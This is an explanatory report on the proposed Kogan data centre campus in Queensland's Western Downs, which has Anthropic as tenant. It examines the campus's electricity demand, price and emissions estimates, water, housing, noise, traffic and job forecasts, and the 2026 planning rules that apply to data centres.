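Adopting Toowoomba's rule in the Western Downs would change little at Kogan under the current plan. The rule covers the operation of data centres connected to the town network, and the finished Kogan campus would rely on rain, recycling and a dam. It would be useful if those sources ran short and the developer asked for town water. It would not cover construction, when the campus needs far more water. A rule designed for Kogan would have to make the developer name a water source for construction and show that existing users would not lose out.

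Zerra DC had not published a revised water plan by early December, although it had accepted in a filing that water was a reasonable concern. The state now has a reason to ask for one, because its order to the council listed water security among the project's possible impacts, according to The Queenslander, and Deputy Premier Bleijie said the government wanted data centres that "protect our water".

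## Power: demand, prices and emissions

Liza Balmain also wanted to know how the developer would power the site. Zerra DC has answered this less fully than her question about water. Published descriptions of the application explain how the campus would connect to the grid, but they do not name a generator, wind farm or supply contract. The argument over prices and emissions therefore depends heavily on the campus's electricity demand, for which news reports give different figures.

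### Why reports give both 1.44 and 2.16 gigawatts

The lower figure is better sourced, since Sean took it from the developer's referral to the federal environmental regulator. The figure excludes cooling and the power that transformers and batteries lose as heat. Engineers measure this overhead by dividing a site's total power by its computing power, a ratio they call power usage effectiveness. A site that draws 2.16 gigawatts to run 1.44 gigawatts of computers has a ratio of 1.5.

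A figure of 1.5 is high for a new campus. Large modern data centres commonly average between 1.1 and 1.3 over a year. An air-cooled site in inland Queensland would exceed its average on a 40-degree afternoon, so 1.5 is conceivable for the worst hour of summer, but it would be a poor result for normal running.

The number may have another origin, in the ratings of the electrical equipment. Data Center Map, an industry directory, lists a 540 megavolt-ampere substation in the first stage in its entry *Western Downs Digital Park*, as does Oladimeji. If the other three buildings each had a similar substation, the total would be 2,160 megavolt-amperes. RenewMap, a site that tracks energy projects, lists building 1A at 540 megawatts, apparently mistaking the substation's rating for the building's power capacity. A reporter could have made the same mistake for the whole campus.

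A substation's rating is the most it can carry, and engineers set it above the load they expect, partly so that the site can keep running if a transformer fails. A rating in megavolt-amperes also slightly overstates usable power, because some of the current in an alternating-current network does no work. If 95% of the rating were usable, four substations would deliver about 2.05 gigawatts.

The six-building engineering report also gives a figure of 2.16 gigawatts, so we can't tell from the number alone which calculation produced the "peak" in the news. It is most likely a limit set by the grid connection, which would fit EconoTimes' cautious wording that demand "could potentially reach" it. If it is instead the computing load of an enlarged campus, the campus would need about 2.8 gigawatts in total, assuming total demand is 1.3 times the computing load.

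### From peak demand to annual use

According to MacroBusiness, the finished campus could use up to 47 gigawatt-hours of electricity a day, about a quarter of the roughly 170 gigawatt-hours Queensland now uses daily. MacroBusiness cited an ABC report of 14 September for the 2.16-gigawatt peak but gave no source for the 47 gigawatt-hour figure.

Using 47 gigawatt-hours a day means an average draw of 1.96 gigawatts, or about 17 terawatt-hours a year. The campus would use that much if it ran at 91% of 2.16 gigawatts all year, or if every computer ran at full power and the whole campus drew 1.36 times as much power as the computers alone. Either way, the computers would almost never be idle. MacroBusiness presented the figure as an upper limit for a full campus, which is credible, but it is probably too high for a typical day.

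Modelling of the whole industry points to a lower average. In December 2025, the Clean Energy Finance Corporation (CEFC), a green investment bank owned by the federal government, published forecasts by the consultancy Baringa. The CEFC's *Data centre boom to reshape Australia’s energy future* puts the country's data centre capacity at 4.7 to 7.4 gigawatts by 2035. The full report, *Getting the balance right*, forecasts an "operational capacity" of 2.2 to 3.2 gigawatts. If that means average draw, data centres would use about 45% of their nominal capacity and account for 8–11% of national electricity consumption.

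Data centres can use less power than their listed capacity, partly because they fill up gradually. The Sunshine Coast News found that a Queensland centre listed at six megawatts would provide about one megawatt at first. A campus with one large AI tenant would probably use much more of its capacity than the industry average, because the chips are too expensive to leave idle.

| Assumption | Average draw | Use per day | Use per year | Compared with Queensland's current use |
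|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full 2.16 GW around the clock | 2.16 GW | 52 GWh | 18.9 TWh | 30% |
| Upper figure from MacroBusiness | 1.96 GW | 47 GWh | 17.2 TWh | 28% |
| 1.44 GW around the clock, without cooling | 1.44 GW | 35 GWh | 12.6 TWh | 20% |
| 45% of 2.16 GW | 0.97 GW | 23 GWh | 8.5 TWh | 14% |

*Bowen test* (Hannam, 2026) reported analysts' estimate that the campus could use up to a fifth of the state's grid power, which matches the share for the computers alone at full load. The percentages fall slightly when the campus's own demand is included in the state total. At 47 gigawatt-hours a day, the campus would use 22% of that larger total.

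MacroBusiness puts the campus's electricity use at 47 gigawatt-hours a day and equates this with the use of 1.5 million average Australian households. That number of households is too low, because each would have to use about 11,400 kilowatt-hours a year. The benchmark for a home in south-east Queensland is 5,024, according to the Sunshine Coast News. At that rate, the same electricity would supply 3.4 million homes, more than Queensland has.

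Even the lowest figure in the table is a very large load. The Tomago aluminium smelter in New South Wales, which draws about 0.95 gigawatts, is Australia's largest energy user, according to the Climate Council's *Pollution Pipeline* (2026).

### Where the power would come from

The campus would draw its power from the grid through the nearby Braemar substation. The coal and gas power stations around Kogan sell into a shared market, so they would not supply the campus directly unless someone built a private line. Being close to them would give the campus no claim on their output.

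The area has strong power lines, but its power stations could not spare the 1.96 gigawatts the campus would need. Kogan Creek, Darling Downs and the two Braemar stations have a combined capacity of roughly 2.4 gigawatts, so the campus would need about four-fifths of what they can produce. They already serve other customers, and the Braemar stations are gas turbines that mostly start up when prices are high.

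The first stage's battery system would smooth the supply and keep the computers running through short interruptions, but its size is not public. A large battery elsewhere in the district is not part of the project, though its capacity is also 540 megawatts. Open Electricity's *Western Downs* gives that battery's storage as 1,080 megawatt-hours, enough to run the finished campus for about 33 minutes at 1.96 gigawatts. A battery of that size can help meet an evening peak but cannot cover a week without wind. Large data centres usually keep diesel generators for long outages, but neither Oladimeji nor Data Center Map lists any among the first stage's equipment.

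Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Secures Huge Deal For Australia AI Data Centre*, reported that the campus would use renewable energy. *Anthropic签署首份澳大利亚数据中心租赁协议*, published by the Chinese news site DoNews, reported that the supply would be entirely renewable and that Anthropic would pay for the grid connection. Those two promises would answer much of the objectors' case. However, neither article is detailed enough to rely on, as neither names a wind farm, a contract or a date, and DoNews's disclaimer states that an AI model wrote its text.

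Most data centres that describe themselves as renewable have signed power purchase agreements, according to The Conversation. The operator agrees to buy a wind or solar farm's output at a set price but still draws its power from the grid. The contract adds supply if the farm would not otherwise exist, but if the farm already operates, it mostly changes who can claim credit for the output. A solar contract can match a data centre's annual electricity use even if the centre runs on coal and gas every night.

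Matching 17 terawatt-hours a year would take roughly 6.5 gigawatts of new wind and solar capacity, if average output were 30% of the maximum. Such a large building programme would also need land and transmission lines. The Queensland Renewable Energy Council, an industry body, has welcomed the project as a sign of the region's diverse energy resources, Oladimeji reported. Its members would gain a lot of work if Zerra DC or Anthropic paid for new supply.

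### How the campus could raise power prices

Queensland belongs to the National Electricity Market, which covers eastern and southern Australia. Every five minutes the Australian Energy Market Operator accepts generators' offers, cheapest first, until supply meets demand. The last offer accepted sets the price for everyone.

Suppose Queensland needs 7 gigawatts on a mild evening. Generators offer 7.5 gigawatts at up to A$80 a megawatt-hour, and the next 2 gigawatts cost A$150. A new load of 0.4 gigawatts would leave the price at A$80. A load of 2 gigawatts would push it to A$150, and buyers would pay that price for all 9 gigawatts. At noon on a sunny day, the same load might barely change the price, because solar farms often have more power than they can sell.

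The campus would need power both at midday and in the evening. It is expected to be used mainly for inference, which is hard to delay until midday because users are waiting for answers. High evening prices eventually attract new generators and batteries, which bring prices back down, but a wind farm can take years to plan and build, and Zerra DC wants to open its first building in 2027.

Baringa's modelling, as reported by the CEFC, found that data centres could raise wholesale prices by 26% in New South Wales and 23% in Victoria by 2035 if nobody adds renewables and storage for them. The Climate Council's *Clouded Future* (2026) puts the rise in Queensland at 14%, a figure the organisation cited in a statement criticising the state government, *Queensland Government would raise power prices and pollution with data centre gamble*. Its figures for the other two states are identical to Baringa's,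 so all three probably come from the same model. AAP's *Dirty data* (2026) reported in November a 20% rise across the main grid, which is also Baringa's figure. These estimates are therefore mostly from one study, not independent findings.

These forecasts cover the whole industry and don't estimate Kogan's effect separately. Baringa published its work eight months before the council received the application and expected most new centres to be in Sydney and Melbourne. At 1.96 gigawatts, Kogan alone would equal 61% to 89% of the operational capacity forecast for all of Australia in 2035. If the campus were built at full size without new supply, Queensland prices could well rise by more than 14%.

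Household bills would rise by much less than wholesale prices, since wholesale power makes up only about a third of a typical bill. A 14% wholesale increase would add about 5%, or roughly A$95, to a A$2,000 annual bill. The Western Downs would not bear the increase alone, because the state subsidises regional electricity so that households outside the south-east pay similar prices to those in Brisbane. Large industrial users would be affected more, and the Climate Council warns that data centres could price them out.

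The CEFC found that an extra 3.2 gigawatts of renewable generation and 1.9 gigawatts of batteries across the country by 2035 would contain the price rises. That much renewable generation would not match the data centres' full consumption. Kogan alone would need about twice as much for an exact match at its upper figure. A smaller amount might be enough to hold prices steady, especially with batteries that could discharge in the evening.

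Defenders of the project can fairly say that Queensland would need new electricity supply without it. The Grattan Institute, a think tank, argues that Australia is building too little generation, transmission and storage for electric cars, a growing population and homes switching from gas, and would face this problem even if data centres went elsewhere. But delays in building that supply become much more expensive when a data centre adds its demand within two or three years. The project also has competition from other data centres. The Climate Council counted 225 waiting to connect to the main grid, more than double the number a year earlier.

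### Network charges and blackouts

A large customer can also make electricity cheaper for everyone else. The cost of a transmission network hardly depends on how much power flows through it, and the Australian Energy Regulator caps the revenue that Powerlink, Queensland's state-owned transmission company, can collect each year. When a big new user pays part of that revenue, other customers pay less.

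The saving disappears if the new user needs expensive upgrades that it doesn't pay for. It isn't known how much Kogan would contribute to shared network costs or how much it would add to them. If it contributed A$60 million a year and added A$40 million, other customers would be A$20 million better off. If the amounts were reversed, they would be A$20 million worse off.

Connecting a data centre to the grid can require substantial works. An 800-megawatt data centre proposed for Bundey in South Australia includes four substations and four double-circuit transmission lines, according to SolarQuotes. Kogan's connection should cost less for its size, but another 2 gigawatts of demand could overload lines further away. Under the usual rules, the new user pays for the equipment that serves it alone, and all customers pay for upgrades to the shared network.

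The wholesale effect is likely to be larger than the network effect. Transmission makes up less than a tenth of a household bill, so even a 20% cut in transmission charges would save under 2%, while a 14% wholesale increase would add 5%. Residents' bills would probably fall only if new generation and storage started operating at about the same time as the computers. The developer's plan to build in four stages makes that easier. The first building would use about 4 terawatt-hours a year, assuming it used a quarter of the upper figure, and Anthropic has signed for no more than that.

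Reliability depends on the same timing, and also on how the campus behaves at peak demand and during network faults. Queensland's record demand is about 11 gigawatts, and a campus drawing 2 gigawatts on the hottest evening of the year would use up much of the reserve the state keeps for breakdowns. Zerra DC could reduce that risk by agreeing to cut its load when the market operator warns of a shortage. If a network fault made all four buildings switch to batteries at once, the grid would instantly lose 2 gigawatts of demand, well over twice the output of Kogan Creek, and generators would have to cut their output quickly to keep the system stable. Engineers can design for this, and a connection agreement could reasonably cover it.

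### Testing the emissions estimates

The Climate Council made its two best-known claims on 17 September, when it said the campus would use three times as much power as Brisbane's 1.4 million residents and add 6.6 million tonnes of climate pollution a year. The Queenslander published both claims without explaining how the council calculated them.

Dividing the emissions estimate of 6.6 million tonnes by the 17 terawatt-hours in MacroBusiness gives 0.38 tonnes per megawatt-hour. Queensland's grid emits around 0.7, one of the highest rates in the country, because most of its power still comes from coal. At the grid's present rate, a campus using 17 terawatt-hours would account for about 12 million tonnes, so the estimate is not inflated.

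The Climate Council probably assumed that the campus would average about 1 gigawatt, roughly half the draw behind the "quarter of Queensland" headline. That average would fit both of its claims. At 0.7 tonnes per megawatt-hour, 6.6 million tonnes corresponds to 9.4 terawatt-hours a year. On the south-east Queensland benchmark, 1.4 million people living 2.5 to a home use about 2.8 terawatt-hours a year, and the Brisbane comparison triples that to 8.4. The Climate Council may instead have assumed higher consumption met mainly by gas, since an efficient gas station emits a little under 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour. But the campus would then use about six times as much power as Brisbane's homes, so the first explanation fits better.

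By November the estimate had risen by a quarter in two months, probably because it assumed higher electricity use. *Pollution Pipeline* estimated that the campus would emit 8.3 million tonnes a year by 2035, more than the Stanwell coal station emits, if no new solar, wind and storage were built to match its demand.

Baringa's results suggest that both figures may be too high for the 2030s. Baringa calculated that, without new renewables, data centre growth across the whole market would add about 6 million tonnes of emissions a year by 2035, which is less than the Climate Council attributes to Kogan alone. That is between 0.24 and 0.36 tonnes per extra megawatt-hour. The rate is presumably this low because much of today's coal capacity will have closed by then. At those rates, 17 terawatt-hours at Kogan would add 4 to 6 million tonnes.

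Queensland may not follow that path. The state government plans to keep its coal stations running into the 2040s, and an extra 2 gigawatts of steady demand would strengthen the commercial case for doing so. At the upper figure for electricity use, emissions would be between 4 and 12 million tonnes, with the low end depending on coal closures that the state has not committed to. If the computers ran at the industry's average rate, emissions would be about half that.

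Some critics accept that the outcome is still open. Alexander Hoysted of the Carbon Zero Initiative, which produced the November estimate with the Climate Council, told AAP that data centres "don't have to drive up power prices and pollution". Chris Briggs, research director at the Institute for Sustainable Futures in Sydney, thought data centres could either reverse or speed up the clean-up of the power system. For Kogan, new wind and solar farms with enough storage could bring the net increase close to zero over a year.

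### What the developer, Anthropic and the state have offered

Zerra DC has accepted that power is a reasonable concern, but neither it nor Anthropic offered an energy commitment when Reuters reported the submissions in November. A useful commitment would tie each building to new generation and storage of a stated size by a stated date, because a wind farm that opens five years after the building would not help with bills in the meantime. As anchor tenant, Anthropic is well placed to ask for this.

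The Queensland government refused, citing competition, to back a federal plan to make data centres invest in new renewable power, having promised almost A$2 billion the year before to support coal and gas (Renew Economy's *Data giant says its happy with renewable mandate*). The federal government still intended to legislate, according to *Australia is preparing to impose its data centre energy rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

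The state's approach has practical advantages, because coal and gas stations can run at night and the existing ones need no new planning approval. But somebody else has to replace every megawatt-hour they sell to the campus, and once their spare output runs out, the state would have to pay for new plant or find an investor who will. In *The Queensland LNP plan for coal-powered data centres*, Edis (2026) estimated that new coal power would cost A$20 billion for each data centre and expected taxpayers to bear the cost.

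## Land, housing, noise, roads and jobs

Higher power prices and emissions would affect people across Queensland, but the noise, trucks and pressure on rents would mainly affect people near Kogan, who would also have the best chance of getting a job at the data centre. In the filing that Reuters reported, Zerra DC accepted that noise, roads and housing are reasonable concerns.

### What the land is now

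The Wambo feedlot was still operating on the 725.5-hectare site when Whiteman visited in October. A feedlot is a type of farm that depends little on the soil, because the cattle are kept in yards and eat delivered feed before slaughter. But EconoTimes calls the site "former farmland", and Craze writes of "thousands of hectares of grazing land", which is far larger than the property.

Reports differ on whether the campus would take over the feedlot's yards. Craze reported that it would replace the feedlot, while Whiteman placed the site behind it. Both could be right if the property has yards in one part and open paddocks in the rest. If the cattle stayed, the district would keep the feedlot's jobs, but the campus's water use would add to the feedlot's.

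The buildings would cover very little of the property. The four data centres, at 36,000 square metres each, would cover 14.4 hectares, or 2% of the site, if they are single-storey. The application's total floorspace of about 195,000 square metres would equal 2.7% of the site. Substations, batteries, roads, the concrete plant and the workers' village would need more land, but even if they covered four times the total floorspace, the developed area would be under 100 hectares.

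The land lies in the Kogan East Special Industry Area, so the planning scheme does not reserve it for agriculture. Queensland has a separate law to protect valuable cropping land, the Regional Planning Interests Act, but it mainly restricts mining and gas and would not by itself stop a data centre. Kalaycı (2026), in *Anthropic, Avustralya AI Merkezine İlk Adımı Attı*, a Turkish summary of the CNN report, mentions rich clay soils that farmers can work all year, but this describes the district, and the soil on this property may be poorer. An objection based on losing prime farmland is therefore fairly weak, although a resident could still reasonably object to the district becoming more industrial.

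PlanningAlerts' *1933 Dalby-Kogan Road Kogan QLD* lists a separate 2026 application for "major electricity infrastructure" at the data centre's address. It could be part of the data centre's grid connection or an unrelated project, such as a battery. If it is part of the connection, the council would need to consider the two applications together to see the full effect on neighbours.

### An objection from the gas industry

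QGC, Shell's Queensland gas business, objected to the project and asked the council not to approve it until Zerra DC guarantees that the campus will not affect gas operations, according to a Capital Brief report cited in Voltgrid News' *Anthropic Queensland Data Centre* (2026). QGC did not use an activist group's template, and it offered to work with the developer. Shell said it was not opposed to data centres in general.

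Gas companies in Queensland can hold rights to the gas under land they don't own. They need access to that land for wells, pipelines and maintenance, and a large building can make the gas beneath it impossible to reach. Industrial zoning keeps factories away from homes but does not settle which industry gets priority. According to Kalaycı, the region has more than 6,000 gas wells, so the conflict was foreseeable. An agreement on access and safe distances could probably resolve it, so QGC's objection is easier to satisfy than most of the others.

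Zerra DC has its own reason to stay on good terms with the gas companies. Voltgrid News reported that the developer proposes to meet most of its construction water needs with treated water from nearby gas operations. That would fill much of the gap in its water plan, but it may not please farmers. According to Kalaycı, some blame the gas industry for drying up their bores and resent that developers can now have water for a data centre.

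### How builders push up rents

A small town cannot add houses quickly, so construction workers who arrive in large numbers compete with existing tenants for homes. If a family can afford A$450 a week for a three-bedroom house, three workers who each get a weekly housing allowance of A$250 from their employer can offer A$750. The landlord gains, and the family has to pay more, share or leave town. When the work ends, rents fall, and anyone who bought a rental house at the top of the market may lose money. The Western Downs went through this cycle with coal seam gas in the early 2010s, when rents rose steeply in towns such as Chinchilla and Miles, then dropped after the construction crews left.

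Dalby would have few rentals available for a large number of new tenants. The town has about 13,000 people, which implies roughly 5,000 homes. If a third of those are rentals and 1 to 2% of the rentals are vacant, as has been common in regional Queensland in recent years, about 17 to 33 would be available. This is an estimate, but even twice that vacancy rate would leave fewer than 70.

Zerra DC's answer is a temporary village on the site for up to 1,500 construction workers, with recreational facilities. The application forecasts about 1,500 direct construction jobs, so the village would be large enough if that figure is right and covers the busiest period. In a September AAP story that The Queenslander published, Mayor Andrew Smith said construction alone could create more than 2,000 jobs. If 2,000 people worked on the site at once and none already lived locally, 500 would need housing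 outside the village. At three to a house, they would fill 167 houses, at least five times the estimated number vacant.

The village would not meet the housing needs of several other groups. Surveyors and the crews building the village would arrive before it opens. Managers on long contracts may want to bring their families. The application forecasts 2,120 indirect construction jobs at suppliers and other businesses. Many of these would be in Brisbane or elsewhere, but some would be in Dalby.

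Permanent staff would need ordinary homes too, and the first would start work before construction finished. One finished building would employ about 350 people if it had a quarter of the forecast operating workforce. If half of them moved to the district, they would need up to 175 homes while the other three buildings were going up. The village would therefore protect renters less well after the first stage, unless somebody built houses in the meantime.

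Other projects would compete with the data centre for workers and houses. The *Surat Basin population report 2024*, from the Queensland Government Statistician's Office, describes a 42-turbine wind farm under construction in 2023–24, a second stage of 41 turbines starting, and gas companies drilling near Dalby. That work may be finished before construction starts at Kogan. However, Western Downs Regional Council's *Annual Report 2024-2025* puts the region's investment pipeline at more than A$7.5 billion, and the campus's A$14.5 billion construction cost is almost double that. A housing study that considered only the data centre would probably understate the pressure on housing.

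Workers who eat, drink and exercise in a self-contained village also spend less in Dalby, so shopkeepers and renters have somewhat different interests. The council could partly help both groups by requiring the village to open before the workforce passed a set size, and by asking its operator to buy food, laundry and maintenance locally. The Queensland Government's list of questions for developers, *Understanding the project key questions for proponents*, includes how they would avoid putting pressure on local housing. Zerra DC has seriously addressed this for its construction workers, but its answer is much less complete for everybody else.

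### Cooling fans and generators

The dry cooling design that saves water at Kogan would probably make more noise than an evaporative system. It moves far more air for the same cooling capacity, so it needs more fan power, and the fans have to run day and night.

A 1-gigawatt campus proposed on Mamre Road in Western Sydney would have 936 cooling units and 852 diesel backup generators, according to the NSW Planning Portal. At the same ratio of equipment to computing load, Kogan would have about 1,350 cooling units and 1,230 generators, though the real numbers depend on the design. The Queenslander confirms that the Kogan plan includes backup generators but does not say how many.

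In the Cove's *Cluster Boom* (2025), an article about data centres in the Sydney suburb of Lane Cove, explains that planners assess noise mainly by loudness and frequency. They usually state loudness in dB(A), decibels adjusted to match human hearing, and an increase of 10 decibels sounds roughly twice as loud. The adjustment gives little weight to low frequencies, so a measurement in dB(A) can understate a deep hum. A hum also travels further and passes through walls more easily than a hiss.

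Two rules of thumb give a rough estimate of how loud such a campus might be. Doubling the number of identical machines adds 3 decibels, and doubling the distance from them subtracts 6. If one large cooling unit produced 60 decibels at 10 metres, 1,350 of them would add 31, for a total of 91. At one kilometre, which is a hundred times further away, the level would be 40 decibels lower, or 51. It would be 45 at two kilometres and 39 at four.

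The real levels would differ from these. Air, soft ground and buildings absorb sound, and quieter fans or acoustic walls could cut the noise considerably. But on a still winter night, a layer of warm air above cold air can bend sound back towards the ground and carry it further. Queensland's noise policy sets a goal of no more than 30 decibels inside a home at night, and an open window blocks only about 5 to 10. On these figures, a house two kilometres away with a window open would have 35 to 40 decibels indoors, above the goal. One five kilometres away would have about 27 to 32, close to the goal.

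The published accounts of the application don't include modelled noise levels or the distance to the nearest house, so nobody can tell from them whether the noise objection is justified. The size of the site helps the developer, because a square of 725.5 hectares would be about 2.7 kilometres across and buildings in the middle could be more than a kilometre from the boundary. By contrast, the three Lane Cove data centres, one operating, one approved and one proposed, are within 600 metres of each other in a suburban business park.

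The area already has some industrial noise. w.media puts the Daandine power station about 1.6 kilometres from the site, and the Braemar gas-fired power stations are also close. The Braemar turbines run only some of the time, but the data centre would run all night, when people notice noise most.

Backup generators are much louder than fans but would rarely all run at once. The operator would have to test them regularly. If each of 1,230 generators ran for half an hour a month, only during weekday working hours, about four would be running at any moment in those hours. The council could reasonably limit testing to those times. During a long blackout, most would run together, and neighbours would hear them throughout.

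Construction would bring noise from earthmoving, trucks and the concrete batching plant for four to six years. The people closest to it would probably be workers sleeping in the village, including those on night shift, who sleep during the day. After the first building opened, they would also hear its fans. A noise study that covered only permanent houses would leave out the largest group of people living near the machinery.

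### Traffic on Dalby-Kogan Road

At the peak of construction, the campus would generate about 200 light-vehicle and 230 heavy-vehicle movements a day, according to w.media's report on the application. Each movement is a one-way trip, so about 115 trucks would arrive and leave each day. Over a 12-hour day, a truck would enter or leave about every three minutes. Some would carry transformers, cranes or prefabricated sections too large for an ordinary traffic lane, and would slow the traffic behind them.

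The forecast number of cars is low because of the village. If all 1,500 workers drove in from Dalby each day, two to a car, they would make 1,500 light-vehicle movements, over seven times the forecast. The forecast therefore holds only if the village opens on time and most workers live there. Even then, traffic could surge on days when crews change over and hundreds of people go home together.

Heavy trucks would also do most of the damage to the road. Wear rises with roughly the fourth power of the weight on each axle, so an axle carrying eight tonnes does about 4,000 times as much damage as one carrying one tonne. The state's questions for developers include whether they need council roads and have budgeted for upgrades or repairs. Ratepayers will pay for any damage to council roads that Zerra DC doesn't cover.

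A privately owned rail siding in Dalby, about 35 kilometres from the site, could take some bulk materials. That would reduce truck traffic on the highway from the coast and in the towns along it, but trucks would still have to carry everything along the last stretch to Kogan. The siding would do least for people who live on or use Dalby-Kogan Road, who have the most reason to complain about the traffic.

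Traffic would be much lighter after construction. The application forecasts about 120 vehicle movements a day at the finished campus, 30 of them by heavy vehicles. A full feedlot may already generate about as many trucks. If each of 24,000 cattle ate 11 kilograms of feed a day, they would need 264 tonnes, or about seven large truckloads. Other trucks bring in young cattle and take finished ones away. Roads are therefore a serious problem for four to six years and probably a minor one after that.

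### Testing the job forecast

The application forecasts about 1,400 permanent jobs on the site, more than the "1000 jobs or more" that Smith has quoted. Critics often point out that data centres employ few people for their size. The A$3.1 billion Marsden Park centre in Sydney will have 265 permanent jobs and 220 during construction, according to the NSW Government.

The Kogan jobs forecast is fairly close to Marsden Park's relative to cost. Marsden Park would have about 85 permanent jobs for each billion dollars, and Kogan about 97 for each billion of its A$14.5 billion construction cost. But both numbers are forecasts, and the two projects may count costs differently. A campus with four identical buildings could also share security, management and maintenance staff, so it should need fewer people per building than a single centre.

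The project's own traffic forecast is hard to reconcile with 1,400 jobs. Of the 120 daily movements, 86 would be light vehicles and four would be buses, which means 43 cars and two buses arriving each day. They would bring about 150 people if the buses were full. With 1,400 employees working rotating shifts around the clock, about 700 might be on site on a given day. Either the campus would have far fewer workers than the economic assessment assumes, or the roads would be much busier than the transport assessment predicts.

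The water figures fit the higher job forecast better. The application lists 16.5 kilolitres a day, which Craze reported as the total for the whole campus but w.media says is for a single building. On w.media's reading, four buildings would use 66 kilolitres a day, which is still small for an industrial site. Each building's figure includes 10.6 kilolitres of drinking water, enough for about 210 people at 50 litres a day each, or roughly 850 people across the campus.

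The traffic figure may also describe one building, although w.media attributes it to the completed campus. Four times as many vehicles would bring in about 600 people a day, roughly matching the other estimates. To settle this, the council should ask Zerra DC for a staffing plan with the number of people on each shift before anyone relies on the 1,400 figure.

Even if the forecast is right, the jobs would arrive gradually. Anthropic has signed only for the first stage, which would bring about 350 jobs if staff are spread evenly across the four buildings. Some would go to newcomers because the work requires electricians, cooling technicians and people who can repair computer hardware. Farms and feedlots also need electricians and mechanics, and might lose them to an employer that pays more. According to Kalaycı's summary, agriculture is the area's biggest employer, so the loss of these workers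 could be noticeable.

The economic assessment estimates that the finished campus would contribute about A$760 million a year in gross value added, the value of what businesses produce minus what they buy from others. That total covers all of Queensland and includes suppliers, as well as profits, much of which would go to investors elsewhere. Wages are a better guide to what the district would keep. If 1,400 employees earned an average of A$120,000, they would receive A$168 million a year, about 3% of the Western Downs' A$5.28 billion regional product. That would be a substantial gain for a district of about 35,000 people, but modest relative to the A$32 billion investment.

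### What the district has been promised

Zerra DC and Anthropic have promised local people long-term careers, but the published accounts mention no training places, hiring target, community fund or minimum share of contracts for local firms. Other companies have made more specific offers. Microsoft opened a Datacentre Academy with TAFE NSW, the public training provider in New South Wales, and supported 14 local projects across Australia in a year. An academy in Dalby would need to open well before the first data centre building to help local applicants much, because training technicians takes time.

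The state's questions for developers also cover community funds, how an outsider could audit claims about local spending, and what happens to agreements if the project changes owners. The last question is particularly relevant here because the campus has several investors and Anthropic would be a tenant. If Anthropic left at the end of its lease, its promises might mean little unless the owner also had to honour them.

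According to Kalaycı, Smith hopes the project will not only create jobs but also diversify the economy and give young people who have left a reason to come back. That is a reasonable ambition for a farming and gas district, and even a few hundred technical jobs could help. He also hopes for investment in water infrastructure. Local firms could gain from catering, transport and maintenance work, but little of their support appears in the official count, which recorded only two submissions in favour of the project.

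The mayor has to promote the region while leading the council that assesses the application. In an undated Western Downs Regional Council brochure, *Establish your business in the Western Downs*, he told businesses that the council understood "the importance of fast approval processes". Residents who already distrusted the council could take that as a sign that it favours developers. But he has also said that job numbers cannot decide the application and has backed the state's order to wait, which both count against that reading.

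## The rules governments were writing in 2026

Angela Prenzler complained in The Queenslander on 1 December that no government had specific legislation to prevent or reduce the campus's effects, and she was right in substance. One Queensland law mentioned data centres at the time, but it only excluded them from a faster approval process. The other measures written for data centres were voluntary or unfinished.

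| Measure | Status on 1 December 2026 | Effect at Kogan |
|---|---|---|
| Queensland's general planning law | In force | Governs the application, but has no standards for data centres |
| Ban on fast-tracking data centres | State parliament passed it in August | Keeps the campus in the ordinary process |
| Community benefit system for wind, solar and large batteries | In force since July 2025 | Does not cover data centres |
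| State framework for data centres | In preparation | None yet |
| Federal expectations for data centres | Public since March | Voluntary, though Anthropic agreed to follow them |
| Federal standards for data centres | Due in early 2027 | None yet |

New South Wales has detailed energy and water requirements for data centres, and Queensland has no equivalent, according to Gadens. The firm thinks the lack of one arguably makes a council's decision easier to challenge in court, because an opponent can say the council applied the wrong criteria. At Kogan, Zerra DC could challenge a refusal based on power prices by arguing that prices are not a planning matter, and an objector could challenge an approval that didn't consider prices by arguing that they are.

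### Why the campus could not use the fast track

In June 2026 the Queensland government introduced a bill that lets the minister declare a development a "State strategic project". The bill's title refers to critical minerals, but its powers apply well beyond them. The minister can make other decision-makers consult the government and give weight to its advice, and objectors then generally lose their right to appeal the merits of the decision. The government can also change how other state laws apply to that one project, or compulsorily acquire land for it.

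Parliament passed the bill on 26 August with an amendment excluding any data centre that operates for research and development or for a commercial purpose, as McCredie and Meurling (2026) explained in *Queensland strategic projects Bill passes, excludes renewables and data centres*. Only a day earlier, Gadens had told developers that nothing in the bill would stop the minister from declaring a data centre. The amendment, set out in Queensland Parliament's *State Development and Public Works Organisation (Critical Minerals) and Other Legislation Amendment* (2026), defines a data centre as a structure whose whole or main use is to provide "compute resources, electronic data storage or computer networking services". The Kogan campus therefore could not qualify for the fast track, although a factory with its own server room still could.

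The exclusion helps the objectors because people who made valid submissions on the campus keep their right to appeal, which a strategic project declaration could have removed. It also addresses much of the concern that AgForce, the state farming body, raised in August, because the new power to take land for private developers depends on such a declaration. The amendment does not mention "coordinated projects", an older, separate category that Queensland had never used for a data centre, so that route remains open in principle.

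Deputy Premier Jarrod Bleijie told parliament that the ban would apply "whilst the government develops the right settings" for data centres under the Planning Act, as it had done for renewable energy. The renewable energy settings are therefore the best guide to what he had in mind.

### What wind and solar developers have to do first

Since 18 July 2025, wind and solar developers in Queensland have had to deal with the host community before they can apply for permission. The state announced the change as *Landmark renewable laws switch-on regional community benefits from today* (Queensland Government, 2025), and the Queensland Government's *Community benefit system overview* describes the process:

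1. The developer carries out a social impact assessment, a study of how the project would affect local life. The study has to cover community engagement, the workforce, housing and local business, according to the Queensland Government's *Purpose and Parameters of Key Instruments under the Queensland Planning framework*.
2. The developer negotiates a community benefit agreement with the council, promising benefits in proportion to the project's social effects. The two sides can use mediation, and the council can charge the developer for its costs.
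3. The developer lodges the application with both documents. Without them the application is not valid, unless the head of the state planning department grants an exception.
4. Members of the public comment, and a state body called the State Assessment and Referral Agency decides the application. Objectors can appeal, as the Queensland Government's *Regulating renewables* confirms.

The council gets its bargaining power from the order of these steps. A wind farm developer needs the council's signature before it can apply, so it has a strong reason to make a decent offer. At Kogan, Zerra DC had already applied, and the council's main tool was the conditions it could attach to an approval. Under Queensland law, those conditions must be relevant to the development or reasonably required by it. The council could probably make the developer repair a road, but it would struggle to require a general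 community fund.

Zerra DC did not have to follow this process because it applies only to the types of development listed in the state's planning regulation, and data centres are not listed. Developers must complete a social study and reach a deal with the council before applying to build even a one-megawatt solar farm, which takes up about two hectares, but not before applying to build a data centre with a computing load of 1,440 megawatts.

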